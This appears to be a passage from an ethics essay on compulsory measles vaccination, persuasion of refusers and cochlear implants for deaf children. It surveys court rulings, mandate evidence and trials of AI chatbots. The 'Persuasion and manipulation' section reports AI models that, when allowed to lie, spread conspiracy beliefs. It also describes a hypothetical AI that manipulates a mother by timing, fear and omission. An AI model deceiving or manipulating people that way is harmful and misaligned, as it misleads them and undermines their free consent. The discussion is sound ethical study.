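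On 17 November 2026 the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2026) announced that the United States, Mexico and Bolivia had lost their measles elimination status, which the United States had held since 2000. A country loses the status when the same strain circulates without a break for at least 12 months, as Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026) explains. Canada lost its status in November 2025 but has since stopped the outbreak responsible, according to 7 News Belize's *PAHO Revokes Measles-Elimination Status for US, Mexico, and Bolivia Amid Regional Surge* (2026). The same article gives PAHO's total for the Americas in 2026 up to mid-November as 58,213 cases and 82 deaths.

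CIDRAP's *US measles cases soar to 588 so far this year* (2026) reports that Ralph Abraham, then the CDC's second-in-command, said in January that losing measles elimination status was the "cost of doing business" and stressed personal freedom. A free society accepts some illness so that people can choose, but Abraham's position is harder to defend when the people harmed include the baby in Wisconsin, who had no choice.

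### Jacobson: a five-dollar fine

The main American ruling on compulsory vaccination came about sixty years before the measles vaccine. Between 1901 and 1903, smallpox infected about 1,600 people in Boston and killed 270. In February 1902, the board of health in neighbouring Cambridge ordered residents to get vaccinated unless they had been successfully vaccinated within the past five years. Massachusetts law allowed such orders and set a five-dollar fine, less than $200 in today's money, for adults who disobeyed. Henning Jacobson, a Lutheran pastor, refused. He said that vaccination had caused him great suffering as a child and had harmed one of his sons. A court fined him, and he appealed up to the U.S. Supreme Court.

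In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905) the Supreme Court upheld the law by seven votes to two. Justice Harlan wrote that the Constitution does not free people from all restraint at all times, and that a community may defend itself against an epidemic much as a person may defend himself against an attacker. Jacobson wanted to prove that vaccination was useless and dangerous. Harlan replied that a legislature may choose between competing medical opinions, and that the Massachusetts legislature had chosen the one most doctors held.

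Harlan also said that a health measure must have a "real or substantial relation" to public health, and that officials may not act in an "arbitrary, unreasonable manner" or go far beyond what public safety requires. The law excused children whose doctors certified them unfit for vaccination, but made no such exception for adults. Harlan said that vaccinating an adult whose health made it dangerous would be "cruel and inhuman in the last degree", and suggested that courts could protect such a person. Jacobson had offered to show only that he had reacted badly to vaccination long before, not that he was unfit for it in 1902.

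The Supreme Court upheld a five-dollar penalty for Jacobson's refusal. It did not allow the state to vaccinate people by force, though the case is sometimes cited as if it did. The highest court in Massachusetts had already said that the authorities had no power to vaccinate Jacobson by force and that the penalty was the worst he faced.

Officials treated poorer men more harshly in the same epidemic. In Boston's cheap lodging houses, policemen held down homeless men while doctors vaccinated them. In 1927 the Supreme Court extended *Jacobson* to let Virginia sterilise Carrie Buck, whom the state had labelled "feeble-minded". Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes", and *Jacobson* was the only precedent he cited. The Court had gone from upholding a small fine to allowing forced sterilisation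 within 22 years, which is a reason for caution about widening the grounds for medical compulsion.

### Vavřička: solidarity with those who cannot have the vaccine

The European Court of Human Rights considered childhood vaccination in *Vavřička and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2021). Czech law requires parents to have their children vaccinated against nine diseases, including measles, polio, hepatitis B and tetanus, unless there is a medical reason not to. Pavel Vavřička had refused the polio, hepatitis B and tetanus vaccines for his two teenage children, and the authorities fined him roughly 100 euros. The other applicants were children whom nursery schools had turned away or removed. One had received every required vaccine except MMR. The parents of another, both biologists, had drawn up their own vaccination schedule.

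The Grand Chamber ruled by 16 votes to one that there was no violation of the right to private life. It accepted that compulsory vaccination interferes with bodily integrity even when, as here, nobody is vaccinated by force. But the penalties were mild. The state could fine a parent only once for a refusal, and the unvaccinated children could still go to primary school. The judges admitted that the younger children had missed an important chance to learn and make friends, but described their exclusion from preschool as a way to protect other children rather than a punishment.

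The Strasbourg judges relied mainly on social solidarity. Some people cannot have a vaccine or get no protection from it, so the judges thought a state could ask everyone else to accept a "minimum risk" on their behalf. The Czech government had told them that about 100,000 children a year receive the vaccines, of whom five or six suffer serious and possibly lasting harm. The judges treated the refuser more like a taxpayer who won't pay his share, which differs a little from Harlan's self-defence argument, where the refuser is a source of danger.

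Solidarity cannot justify requiring all nine vaccines, because Vavřička's children would have protected nobody else by being immune to tetanus. The judges acknowledged this and said that where herd immunity is irrelevant, as with tetanus, a state may still reasonably compel vaccination to protect people against serious disease. For children this is the familiar parens patriae argument. It may well be right, but it is separate from the solidarity argument and needs the kind of evidence about danger to the particular child that Lord Braid demanded in the dog bite case.

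Judge Krzysztof Wojtyczek, the only dissenter, objected to treating the nine diseases together. He wanted the government to show, for each disease, how it spreads, how dangerous it is, how well the vaccine works, how often the vaccine causes harm, and what coverage is needed to stop transmission. He also wanted to know whether countries that merely recommend vaccination had done worse. These are good questions, because tetanus, unlike measles, does not spread between people, and Sweden has long kept measles coverage at around 95 per cent or above without compulsion. But a voluntary policy that works in Sweden may fail where people trust their health service less. The majority let each country decide whether compulsion was needed, which is defensible when the penalty for refusal is 100 euros and a lost nursery place, but would be much less so if people were vaccinated by force.

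### School mandates and religious exemptions in America

American states enforce childhood vaccination mainly by keeping unvaccinated children out of school. The Supreme Court ruled in 1922 that states may do this even when there is no outbreak. Most current disputes are over which children a state must exempt.

A 2019 Maine law ended religious exemptions from the state's vaccine requirements for schoolchildren, and 71 per cent of voters backed the change in a referendum. James Childs, whose son was due to start eighth grade there in August 2026, believes that some vaccines are sinful. He accepted that Maine may require vaccination, but argued that because it excuses some children for medical reasons, it must also excuse his son. NPR's *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court denied his emergency request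 on 3 December. Justices Alito and Gorsuch would have granted it. The order leaves Maine's law in force but does not settle whether a state that allows medical exemptions must also allow religious ones. A similar challenge by Amish families and schools in New York had returned to the Court by October, according to Observer Today's *Clymer Amish return to Supreme Court* (2026), an opinion column sympathetic to the Amish.

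Childs has a point, since an unvaccinated child can spread measles no matter why he is unvaccinated. Maine's best answer is that, by the arithmetic above, a population can safely leave only a few people in a hundred unvaccinated, and children whom the vaccine might injure have the strongest claim to be among them.

West Virginia's governor, Patrick Morrisey, ordered the state to accept religious and conscientious objections to compulsory vaccination, but the state board of education told schools to follow the existing law. Parents in Raleigh County sued, and a local judge ruled for them in November 2025. News and Sentinel's *W.Va. Supreme Court could hear oral arguments in compulsory vaccine lawsuit appeal* (2026) reports that the state's highest court kept the law in force and in October 2026 called for oral arguments. The Intelligencer's *Federal Appeals Court Upholds W.Va. Compulsory Vaccine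 Law* (2026) reports that federal appeal judges had upheld the same law in April in a separate case.

Florida's surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, called for an end to all vaccine mandates. The state proposed dropping only the school-entry requirements for hepatitis B, chickenpox, pneumococcal disease and Hib, a bacterium that can cause meningitis, and kept the one for measles (Sheridan, 2026, *Florida seeks to repeal four vaccines from school entry requirements*). Officials also removed a planned exemption for moral and ethical beliefs from the draft, according to *Exemption for moral, ethical beliefs zapped from DeSantis administration's proposed vax rule* (Sexton, 2026). A legal petition had put the plan on hold by 23 October (Pedersen, 2026, *State hits pause on plans to remove school vaccine mandates*). Paediatricians in the state were seeing more hesitant parents even before any rule changed,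 according to *Florida's surgeon general sought to repeal vaccine mandates. What's the status?* (WFSU News, 2026).

### Whether compulsion works

California provides some of the best evidence that mandates raise coverage. From 2016, it allowed only medical exemptions for schoolchildren. Sindiso Nyathi and colleagues (2019) compared the state with a weighted combination of other states that had followed a similar path before the law, and estimated that the law raised MMR coverage by about 3.3 percentage points. A difference of that size can determine whether a measles outbreak spreads. Counties that started with the lowest coverage generally gained the most. Medical exemptions also rose by 0.4 points, partly because some doctors wrote them for parents who objected for nonmedical reasons, and California tightened the rules in 2019.

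Across Europe the pattern is similar but the evidence is weaker. Olivia Vaz and colleagues (2020) compared 29 countries and found measles coverage 3.7 percentage points higher in those with mandates. Each additional 500 euros on the maximum fine was associated with a further 0.8 points. But countries with and without mandates differ in many other ways, and governments often pass these laws during outbreaks. Italy made ten vaccines compulsory in 2017, and coverage with a first measles dose rose from 87 per cent to about 94 per cent within three years, but the country also had about 5,000 measles cases that year. Outbreaks can raise uptake on their own. In New Mexico, uptake rose by 55 per cent during the response to a 99-case outbreak in 2025, according to CIDRAP's *As US measles cases top 1,300, report details last year's outbreak* (2026).

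Many people who vaccinate because of a mandate were never firmly opposed. In 2006 Saad Omer and colleagues found that whooping cough was about 50 per cent more common in American states where exemptions were easy to get. If signing a form takes less trouble than going to a clinic, some busy parents will sign the form. A mandate makes refusing more trouble than vaccinating, and making vaccination as easy as signing the form would have the same effect on these parents.

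But compulsion can make firm refusers more resistant. Cornelia Betsch and Robert Böhm (2016) had German volunteers play a game in which they chose whether to vaccinate against invented diseases. When the first vaccination was compulsory, people with negative attitudes to vaccination became angry, and their uptake of a second, voluntary vaccine fell by 39 per cent. People may behave differently in a clinic than in a game, but interviews in Australia found a similar reaction. Catherine Helps and colleagues (2018) spoke to parents in New South Wales who still refused to vaccinate after the government withdrew their benefits. Losing the money had strengthened these parents' commitment to refusing and made some of them willing to protest. The study didn't measure how many other parents gave in.

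Victorian England tried heavier pressure for decades. Parliament made smallpox vaccination compulsory for infants in 1853, and magistrates later fined the same parents repeatedly, or jailed them if they did not pay. In 1885 tens of thousands of people marched against the law in Leicester. Parliament gave way in 1898 and let conscientious objectors apply for an exemption. Leicester controlled smallpox largely by isolating patients and quarantining their contacts, and avoided the catastrophe many doctors had predicted.

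On this evidence, mandates usually raise coverage by a few points while making a smaller group angrier, and for measles the gain in coverage will often be worth it. The choice of penalty still matters. Fines put less pressure on rich parents than on poor ones. Exclusion from school protects classmates even if the parents never give in, but it mostly harms the child, who didn't make the decision, and it has little effect on families who run their own schools. Removing exemptions only extends the existing penalty to more people.

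Only force guarantees vaccination, and governments have seldom used it. In 1991 measles spread through two Philadelphia churches that rejected both vaccines and medicine. Nearly 500 members caught it and several children died. The churches taught their own children, so exclusion from public school was no threat. Judges finally ordered doctors to vaccinate some of the children against their parents' wishes. Force was also used in the campaign that eradicated smallpox, a disease that had killed hundreds of millions of people. The historian Paul Greenough (1995) described how vaccinators in India and Bangladesh in the 1970s sometimes broke down doors and held down people who resisted. Greenough thought the coercion left distrust that later health workers would have to deal with. It is hard to say whether the last outbreaks would have ended without coercion.

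### When nobody else needs protecting

Arguments for compulsory vaccination based on herd immunity depend on there being people who cannot protect themselves. A superintelligence might change that by designing a measles vaccine that is safe and effective from birth, during pregnancy and after chemotherapy, and offering it to everyone. Measles could then spread among refusers without reaching anyone who had accepted the vaccine. The vaccination rate needed for herd immunity would no longer matter, and Mill's harm principle would give no reason to coerce an adult.

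A court has already considered a similar case. Los Angeles schools required their employees to get a COVID-19 vaccine, and some employees sued, claiming that it made the illness milder but did not stop people passing it on. In 2024 a panel of federal appeal judges held that, if this was true, *Jacobson* did not justify the mandate. A larger panel of the same court disagreed in 2025, holding that officials need only have reasonably believed that the vaccine would protect public health, which can include making people less ill. The second ruling is easy to understand in a pandemic, when unvaccinated patients may fill hospital beds that others need. Without such an effect on others, though, protecting "public health" only means protecting the refusers' own health, and a law that does this is hard paternalism.

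The solidarity argument weakens as well. A person can hardly have a duty to take a small bodily risk for vulnerable people if taking it wouldn't help them. If protecting them in other ways costs money, people who refuse vaccination may owe a share. That would justify a charge, perhaps about the size of Jacobson's fine, but nothing more intrusive.

Until such a vaccine exists, a defender of opt-in-only help can accept mandates and keep most of the position. The rule governs when a superintelligence may benefit someone for his own sake. Vaccinating him to protect a baby is for the baby's sake, so it is closer to quarantine. But anyone who relies on that exception should have to show that no gentler method would protect the baby, and a very capable system could usually find one. Harm to others therefore gives a superintelligence less justification for coercion than it gave the Cambridge board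 of health, which had only one vaccine to use against a smallpox outbreak.

Only about 3 per cent of the American cases in 2026, some 200, were in people with a record of vaccination. Protecting these people, and the babies and patients who could not have the vaccine, would matter a great deal to them but would probably not prevent most of the cases. Many of the remaining cases would be in adults who had decided for themselves, and opt-in-only help would let them take the risk. But 58 per cent of the people infected in 2026 were 19 or younger, and for most of them a parent had made the decision.

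Only danger to those children themselves can justify intervening. Under Braid's distinction between urgent and routine doses, a judge could order a measles vaccine for a child during an outbreak, but not for one in a town that has had no cases for years.

A superintelligence could often avoid that dispute by curing the disease instead. The two Texas children who died in 2025 died in hospital, where doctors had no drug that could reliably stop the virus. Their parents had not accepted the vaccine but had accepted treatment, so parents like them would very probably agree to a cure once a child was ill. The Philadelphia churches rejected medicine as well as vaccines, so a judge would still have had to order treatment for their children.

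## Trials of changing refusers' minds

A superintelligence limited to opt-in-only help could still talk to people who refuse treatment. Amodei hopes that AI can improve people's understanding of science, and if conversation works well enough, few refusals will be left. The first premise of the avoidable-suffering objection requires that some people will still refuse even after the best possible explanation. Researchers have tested human and AI persuaders, mostly on parents with doubts about vaccines. Many of the trials measured only parents' stated intentions, which are a weak guide to what parents do. A mother who says she will vaccinate her son may never book the appointment.

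### Correcting the facts

In the summer of 2011, Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues showed 1,759 American parents either a text about feeding birds or one of four messages in favour of the MMR vaccine (*Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, 2014). The first message explained there was no evidence linking MMR to autism. The second described the dangers of measles, mumps and rubella, the third told the story of a baby who nearly died of measles, and the fourth showed pictures of sick children.

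None of the four messages made parents more willing to give MMR to a future child. The autism message corrected the false belief that vaccines cause autism, but it put off the third of parents with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines. Among these parents, an estimated 45 per cent of those who read the correction said they were very likely to give MMR, against 70 per cent of those who read about birds. The frightening pictures strengthened the belief that vaccines cause autism, and the frightening story about the baby raised the estimated share of parents who thought serious side effects very likely from 7.7 to 13.8 per cent.

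Nyhan and colleagues suspected that parents whose concern about autism was answered had then thought of other objections. If so, autism was never their only reason for doubting the vaccine, and answering that concern could not remove all their doubts. The drop in intention to vaccinate may not be typical, though. Nyhan wrote in 2021 that corrections usually make people's beliefs at least somewhat more accurate, and that others had exaggerated how often corrections backfire. Parents who are only given a page of text also have no chance to say what worries them.

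### Motivational interviewing

The psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed motivational interviewing as a style of counselling, at first for people with drink and drug problems, who often both want and don't want to change. The interviewer asks open questions, reflects the answers back, and acknowledges what the person is already doing well. He offers information only after asking permission. He avoids arguing, and helps her notice any gap between what she wants and what she is doing, so that the reasons for changing come from her.

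*A postpartum vaccination promotion intervention using motivational interviewing techniques* (Gagneur, Lemaître and colleagues, 2018) describes sessions of about 20 minutes with mothers one or two days after they gave birth, in a maternity ward in Sherbrooke, Quebec, where vaccination is free and voluntary. In the regional vaccine registry, 75.9 per cent of the babies whose mothers had a session were up to date with their vaccines at seven months, compared with 68.6 per cent of babies whose mothers had not been approached.

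This is one of the few studies to count vaccinations rather than intentions, but the researchers did not assign mothers at random. The comparison group had more babies who had needed special care and more with older siblings, and such babies were less likely to be up to date in either group. After adjustment, babies whose mothers had a session were about 8 per cent more likely to be fully vaccinated, a gain of between five and six percentage points. That is a good result for one short conversation, similar in size to the effect of some vaccine mandates, but about a quarter of the babies whose mothers had a session were still behind schedule.

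Gagneur, Battista and colleagues (2019) give more detail on who changed their minds in *Promoting vaccination in maternity wards*, a larger study in four Quebec hospitals. They questioned 1,223 parents before and after a session. The share who said they would "certainly" vaccinate at two months rose from 78 to 90 per cent, but most of the gain came from parents who had already answered "probably". Only eight parents answered "certainly not" before the session, and three did afterwards. Firm refusers may also have stayed away, since about 1,500 of the 4,185 invited parents did not take part.

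The parents in the four hospitals were in a randomised trial, but the researchers did not repeat the questionnaire with its control group because they took it as established that a leaflet does not change intentions. In a French trial that did make this comparison, midwives at two hospitals interviewed some of 733 new mothers and gave the rest a leaflet. *A postpartum intervention for vaccination promotion by midwives using motivational interviews* reports that the interviews immediately reduced hesitancy by a third, with the largest reduction among the mothers who were initially most hesitant.

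Ramalli, Cogordan and colleagues (2026) followed up with the French mothers about seven months later in *Sustained impact of motivational interviewing on reducing vaccine hesitancy among postpartum mothers*. They estimated that the interviews had lowered hesitancy by 10 points more than the leaflet, on a 100-point scale. The unadjusted difference was smaller. Among the 407 mothers who answered, hesitancy had fallen by 8.4 points after an interview and 4.1 after a leaflet, and the two groups ended up less than two points apart. The researchers did not count vaccinations, because France makes eleven childhood vaccines compulsory and detecting a difference would have required a bigger sample.

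The case for motivational interviewing looks weaker in a systematic review by other researchers, which pooled trials that did count vaccinations. *Addressing vaccine hesitancy* found only four randomised trials of motivational methods. People in them were 7 per cent more likely to get vaccinated than people who received usual care, but the plausible range ran from 22 per cent less likely to 45 per cent more. Ordinary education made people about 10 per cent more likely to get vaccinated, and that estimate is much firmer because it rests on 55 trials. Interviewing probably helps somewhat, but nobody has yet shown that it works better than a good explanation.

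### Conversations with chatbots

An AI can listen patiently and also know the evidence on almost any claim a person makes. The experiment that drew attention to this was about conspiracy theories. Many psychologists thought people believed these for emotional reasons and that facts would not change their minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then argued against that evidence in a three-round conversation that lasted about eight minutes. A control group talked to it about a neutral topic.

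Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average and was no higher two months later. It fell even among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, though by less. It also fell less among people who distrusted AI or public institutions. In the first of the two studies, nearly three quarters of believers still leaned towards believing their theory afterwards, while 27 per cent thought it more likely false than true, compared with 2 per cent of the control group.

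In 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the article. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the authors had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The corrected data, which they posted that September, changed the sample sizes but left the reduction at about 20 per cent. Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own.

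The effect does not seem to depend on a particular way of talking. *Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025) varied the conversation in eight ways, and the effect persisted in most of them. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026), an AI talked to Republicans who believed that fraud had decided the 2020 election. Arguments tailored to each person's values worked no better than arguments tailored to the information that person had given.

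Vaccines are a harder test, since the parent has to act as well as believe something. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children, as far as they knew, had not been vaccinated against HPV, a virus that causes cervical and some other cancers. Some parents talked for at least three minutes with GPT-4o, which had been given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. Others spent at least as long reading their government's leaflet, and a control group got nothing.

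The leaflet did at least as well as the chatbot. Immediately afterwards, both had made parents more willing to vaccinate. After 45 days, only the parents who had read the leaflet were still more willing than the control group, and the difference was small. Neither led more parents to report a vaccination. Parents were more likely to abandon the chatbot than the leaflet. About 900 parents answered the last survey, too few to rule out a small lasting effect of the chatbot, and 45 days is a short time to arrange an appointment. But the trial doesn't support the idea that a conversation must work better than a page of text because it is personal.

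A larger trial in October 2025, *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent*, had much the same result. It covered 7,368 Americans who were unsure about the vaccine or against it, some of whom did not yet have children. On a 100-point scale, a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo raised their intention to vaccinate a son by 9.7 points and a daughter by 7.7. A CDC brochure raised it by 8.0 and 5.5, and the differences between the two could have been due to chance. The AI produced more changes of over 30 points, which matters here because a superintelligence would be trying to move the people furthest from agreeing.

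The best result for a chatbot comes from China. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave the parents of girls in 90 school classes access to a chatbot for two weeks, while parents in another 90 classes received only the usual local publicity. In the chatbot group, 7.1 per cent of parents booked or got the vaccine for their daughters, compared with 1.8 per cent in the other group. Most of these were bookings, and only 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the comparison group had been vaccinated by the end of the trial. The comparison group was not given a leaflet, so the trial cannot show whether a leaflet would have worked as well as the chatbot.

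### Which refusals moved

The chatbot in China did not make parents more willing to vaccinate. In both groups, willingness started at over 70 per cent and fell slightly. But many more parents in the chatbot group consulted a health professional, 49 per cent against 18 per cent. They had asked the chatbot most often about safety, but also about ages, prices and where to go. It seems to have helped already willing parents take the next step.

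The obstacle for people like these is inconvenience or cost, so it is a mistake to call them refusers. LSHTM, the London public health school where one of the researchers works, points out that high prices and short supplies keep even willing Chinese parents from getting the vaccine. Removing such obstacles can raise vaccination rates far more than argument can. In villages in Rajasthan, Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2010) found that reliable monthly vaccination camps raised the share of fully immunised small children from 6 to 18 per cent. Where parents also received a kilogram of lentils at each visit and a set of metal plates at the end, the share was 39 per cent. Few parents like these would refuse a free vaccine if a superintelligence brought it to their door.

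When a refusal rests on a factual error, the error is also fairly easy to correct. Nyhan's correction reduced belief that vaccines cause autism, and the conversations about conspiracies weakened beliefs that people had held for years. But correcting a belief often doesn't change the decision, either because the belief was not the real reason for it or because the correction wears off.

Distrust is harder to overcome, because a parent who thinks that drug companies have bought the scientists has a reason to discount every study an AI mentions, and may suspect that the companies own the AI too. The French interviews lowered a hesitancy score that partly reflects trust, but the HPV chatbots did not make parents less hesitant about vaccines in general. Still, distrust does not always prevent persuasion, since people who distrust institutions changed their beliefs a little in the conspiracy experiments.

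None of these trials tested refusals that rest on values, such as those of Jehovah's Witnesses or of parents who think a vaccine is sinful. A better explanation of haemoglobin would not have helped Pindo Mulla, who knew that she might die. It also would not help a Witness who no longer believes the doctrine but fears being shunned.

So we cannot estimate from these trials what fraction of people would still refuse after talking to a superintelligence. The trials tested conversations of a few minutes with models that are now well out of date, and a system that could talk to someone for months, remember everything and answer every question would surely do better. It would probably persuade many people who are mistaken or busy, and fewer who are distrustful. We do not know how many it would persuade of those who understand the offer and think it wrong to accept.

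### Persuasion and manipulation

The more skilled a persuader is, the less its success may show that its claims are true. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, told AI models to argue for or against conspiracy theories that 3,996 Americans were unsure about. When allowed to lie, the models could raise belief about as effectively as they could lower it. Participants the AI had misled found it more informative, and trusted AI more, than those it had corrected, so people's sense that a conversation informed them is poor evidence that it did.

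Lying is an easy case. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, in their 1986 history of informed consent, described persuasion as an open appeal to reasons that a person freely accepts as her own. Later writers have proposed several ways to tell when an influence is manipulation instead:

- Robert Noggle says that a manipulator tries to give someone beliefs, feelings or a focus of attention that the manipulator himself thinks are faulty.
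- Cass Sunstein asks whether the influence engages her capacity to reflect and deliberate.
- Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum ask whether it is hidden, so that it works by exploiting a weakness she is not aware of.
- Michael Klenk asks whether the persuader chose his method because it would show her good reasons, or only because it would work.

Suppose Anna refuses the MMR vaccine for her one-year-old son because her nephew stopped talking soon after he had it. An AI asks her about the nephew. It explains that parents often notice the first signs of autism at about the age when children have MMR, so some cases will follow the vaccine by coincidence. It tells her that a Danish study of more than 650,000 children found that autism was no more common among those who had been vaccinated, and that the vaccine does cause a fit with fever in roughly one child in 3,000 or 4,000.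 It also tells her that it thinks she should accept. This is persuasion on all four tests. Anna can look up the study, and the argument works just as well when she knows what the AI hopes she will do.

Now suppose the AI has learned from months of conversation that Anna gives way when she feels like a bad mother. It waits until eleven at night, when the boy has a temperature, and describes an unvaccinated child who died of measles in Texas. It does not mention the risk of fits. Everything it says is true, but it fails the tests. It knowingly leaves her with an incomplete picture by omitting a risk she would want to know about. It also picked the hour because she would be frightened, and the method would work much less well if it told her so. Few of these writers would object if the AI told the same story in the afternoon, along with the figures. Measles does kill children, and a story can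 help someone grasp what a small number means.

Motivational interviewing is a less obvious case. Its founders call it "directive", and a mother who gives her own reasons for vaccinating may not notice that the midwife's questions led her to them. In Quebec the mothers knew the subject and agreed to the session, so little was hidden from them. But they had given birth a day or two before, and Lord Donaldson warned in Re T that tiredness and pain can weaken a patient's will. Some of the mothers in Sherbrooke withdrew because they were too tired, which suggests that the others could have too. It would still have been fairer to ask them again a week later.

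### Whether honest argument can go too far

One view is that truthful argument is always permissible, however skilled the arguer. Mill allowed persuasion and set no limit on how skilful it may be. A sound argument shows Anna a reason that already existed. She can reject it, and if she accepts it, she does so because she sees something she had missed. Withholding a good argument because it would convince her hardly respects her judgement. It would also leave her to others who want to influence her, some of whom are less careful with the truth. Doctors nearly always know more than their patients, and we don't usually think this undermines the patient's consent.

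The opposing view is that a large enough gap in ability makes even honest argument suspect. A parent can get a five-year-old to agree to almost anything by choosing which true things to mention, which is one reason nobody treats a five-year-old's agreement as consent. A superintelligence might be in the same position with an adult. From millions of true statements, it could choose twenty that would lead Anna to agree, and perhaps another twenty that would lead her to refuse. If it could have obtained either answer, her answer mainly reflects which one the system was trying to get. Opt-in-only help would then leave very little suffering in place, but only because it would have become a form of hard paternalism in which the system decides what people should accept and then persuades them to agree.

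The second view is right that an arguer can mislead with true sentences by choosing which ones to say. It goes too far if it condemns every argument from a more capable speaker. A surgeon who shows a patient an X-ray knows far more than she does, but another surgeon can check the same X-ray. We should worry about a persuader that nobody can check and that would have chosen different facts if it had wanted a different answer. A superintelligence could reduce that worry by stating its aim, giving the best case for refusing, letting Anna consult an independent adviser (which might be another AI), and stopping when she asks. It should also give her time, unless the danger is immediate.

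There is some evidence that such safeguards work. In the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, a later correction undid the effect of the misleading conversations, and telling the model to say only accurate things made it much worse at spreading conspiracy theories. Both safeguards work because the theories were false. They would protect Anna fairly well, since her question about autism has a factual answer. They would do less for someone like the patient C, who preferred death to life with one foot. An accurate system could have told him only about amputees who live happily, or only about those who do not, and there would have been no false statement to correct.

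## Deaf parents and cochlear implants for children

Deaf parents who decline a cochlear implant for a deaf child often disagree with the doctors about whether anything is wrong with the child, whereas a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood usually agrees with her doctors that bleeding to death would be bad. The parents use a sign language the child can learn from birth, belong to a community that shares it, and may have hoped for a deaf child. Courts allow doctors to transfuse a Witness's child to save the child's life, but that reason does not apply here because deafness is not life-threatening.

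### What an implant does

Hair cells in the cochlea, the spiral organ of the inner ear, turn sound into nerve signals. In most children born deaf, these cells do not work. A hearing aid makes sound louder, which helps little if few hair cells survive, whereas a cochlear implant bypasses them. A microphone outside the ear picks up sound, a processor converts it into signals, and a transmitter sends these through the skin to an implanted receiver. Electrodes in the cochlea then stimulate the auditory nerve directly.

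Hearing with an implant differs from normal hearing. *Treating Hearing Loss* explains that an implant has few electrodes and the current from each spreads widely, so users find it hard to tell pitches apart or follow speech in a noisy room. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Summary Basis for Regulatory Action* (2026) adds that users often have trouble enjoying music and locating sounds. More than a million people have received implants since the 1980s, and nearly 20 per cent of patients get unsatisfactory results, for reasons that remain unclear.

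A child born deaf has to learn what a cochlear implant's signals mean while she is learning language, whereas an adult who goes deaf can match them to speech she remembers. Young children learn this much more easily than older ones. The American ear surgeons' academy (AAO-HNS) therefore advises in *Pediatric Cochlear Implantation Candidacy* that children with severe hearing loss in both ears receive implants as soon as practicable, including babies between 6 and 12 months old.

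A deaf baby cannot say whether she wants a cochlear implant. If her parents wait until she is 16 to let her decide, she can still have the operation and will probably hear sounds, but she is unlikely to understand speech as well as she would have with an implant at age one. By waiting, her parents have therefore largely made the decision for her. Choosing an early implant also limits her later options, because the operation can destroy whatever natural hearing she has.

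### Results among children

In the best-known American study, John Niparko and colleagues (2010) followed 188 children who received implants before the age of five, along with 97 hearing children of similar ages. Over three years, the implanted children's scores for understanding speech rose by about 10.4 points a year, compared with the 5.4 predicted from their progress before surgery. Their scores for speaking rose by 8.4 points a year instead of the predicted 5.8. On average, they had still not caught up with the hearing children. For each year earlier that children received the implant, their scores rose by about one more point a year.

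The researchers could not assign children to early or late surgery at random, so age may not explain all of that difference. Parents who get an implant for a one-year-old may be richer and quicker to find help. Children did progress faster in better-off families and where parents interacted well with them. But other studies have found a similar pattern. According to *Assistive Hearing Technology for Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Spoken Language Learners*, children who get implants before about 18 months start behind hearing children but then learn spoken language roughly as fast. Children who get them later tend to fall further behind each year.

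Spoken language after implantation varies widely from child to child. *Forecasting Spoken Language Development in Children With Cochlear Implants*, published in December 2025, covered 278 children in Chicago, Melbourne and Hong Kong. In Chicago, the average score of children learning English rose from 75 before surgery to 292 three years after it. The standard deviation at three years was 129, so if the scores followed a bell curve, about one child in six still scored below 163. The Melbourne scores were on a scale where hearing children of the same age average 100. Implanted children there averaged 85 after two years and 70 after three, which may mean that they were falling further behind hearing children.

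Some difficulties last for years after a child gets an implant. *Temporal Auditory Resolution, Timed Motor Responses to Auditory Cues, and Phonological Processing* covers Swedish children aged eight or over, who had used implants for nearly eight years on average. Most of them repeated the consonants in made-up words less accurately than hearing children aged five or six did in other studies.

The operation also carries risks. *Hearing the Deaf* (Ouellette 2011), a law review article, lists damage to the facial nerve, infection, leaking spinal fluid, dizziness and ringing in the ears. Meningitis is rare but can kill. In 2003 Jennita Reefhuis and colleagues reported that 26 of 4,264 American children with implants had developed bacterial meningitis, and that children with implants got the main type at more than 30 times the rate of other children. Much of the risk came from one design, which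 used a small wedge to hold the electrodes in place. Its manufacturer withdrew it in 2002. Doctors now vaccinate children against the bacterium that most often causes the disease.

An early implant is thus a good bet for a child whose parents want her to speak, but it does not guarantee that she will. A family that relies on the implant alone needs to know what will happen if it fails.

### Language deprivation

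A child suffers language deprivation if she cannot get enough of any language, spoken or signed, in her first years. Rachel Mayberry, Elizabeth Lock and Hena Kazmi (2002) showed that the effects can last into adulthood. They tested deaf adults who had all learned American Sign Language (ASL) at school age. Some had been born hearing and had learned to talk before they went deaf, while others had been born deaf and had known little language of any kind before ASL. The first group judged the grammar of ASL sentences much better. In a second experiment, deaf adults who had signed from birth did about as well in English as hearing adults who had learned it as a second language, and both groups did better than deaf adults who had had little early language. Having an early language, spoken or signed, helped people learn another one later.

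The harm extends beyond grammar to mental health. In a 2012 review in *The Lancet*, Johannes Fellinger and colleagues reported that deaf children who cannot make themselves understood at home are four times as likely to have mental health disorders as those who can.

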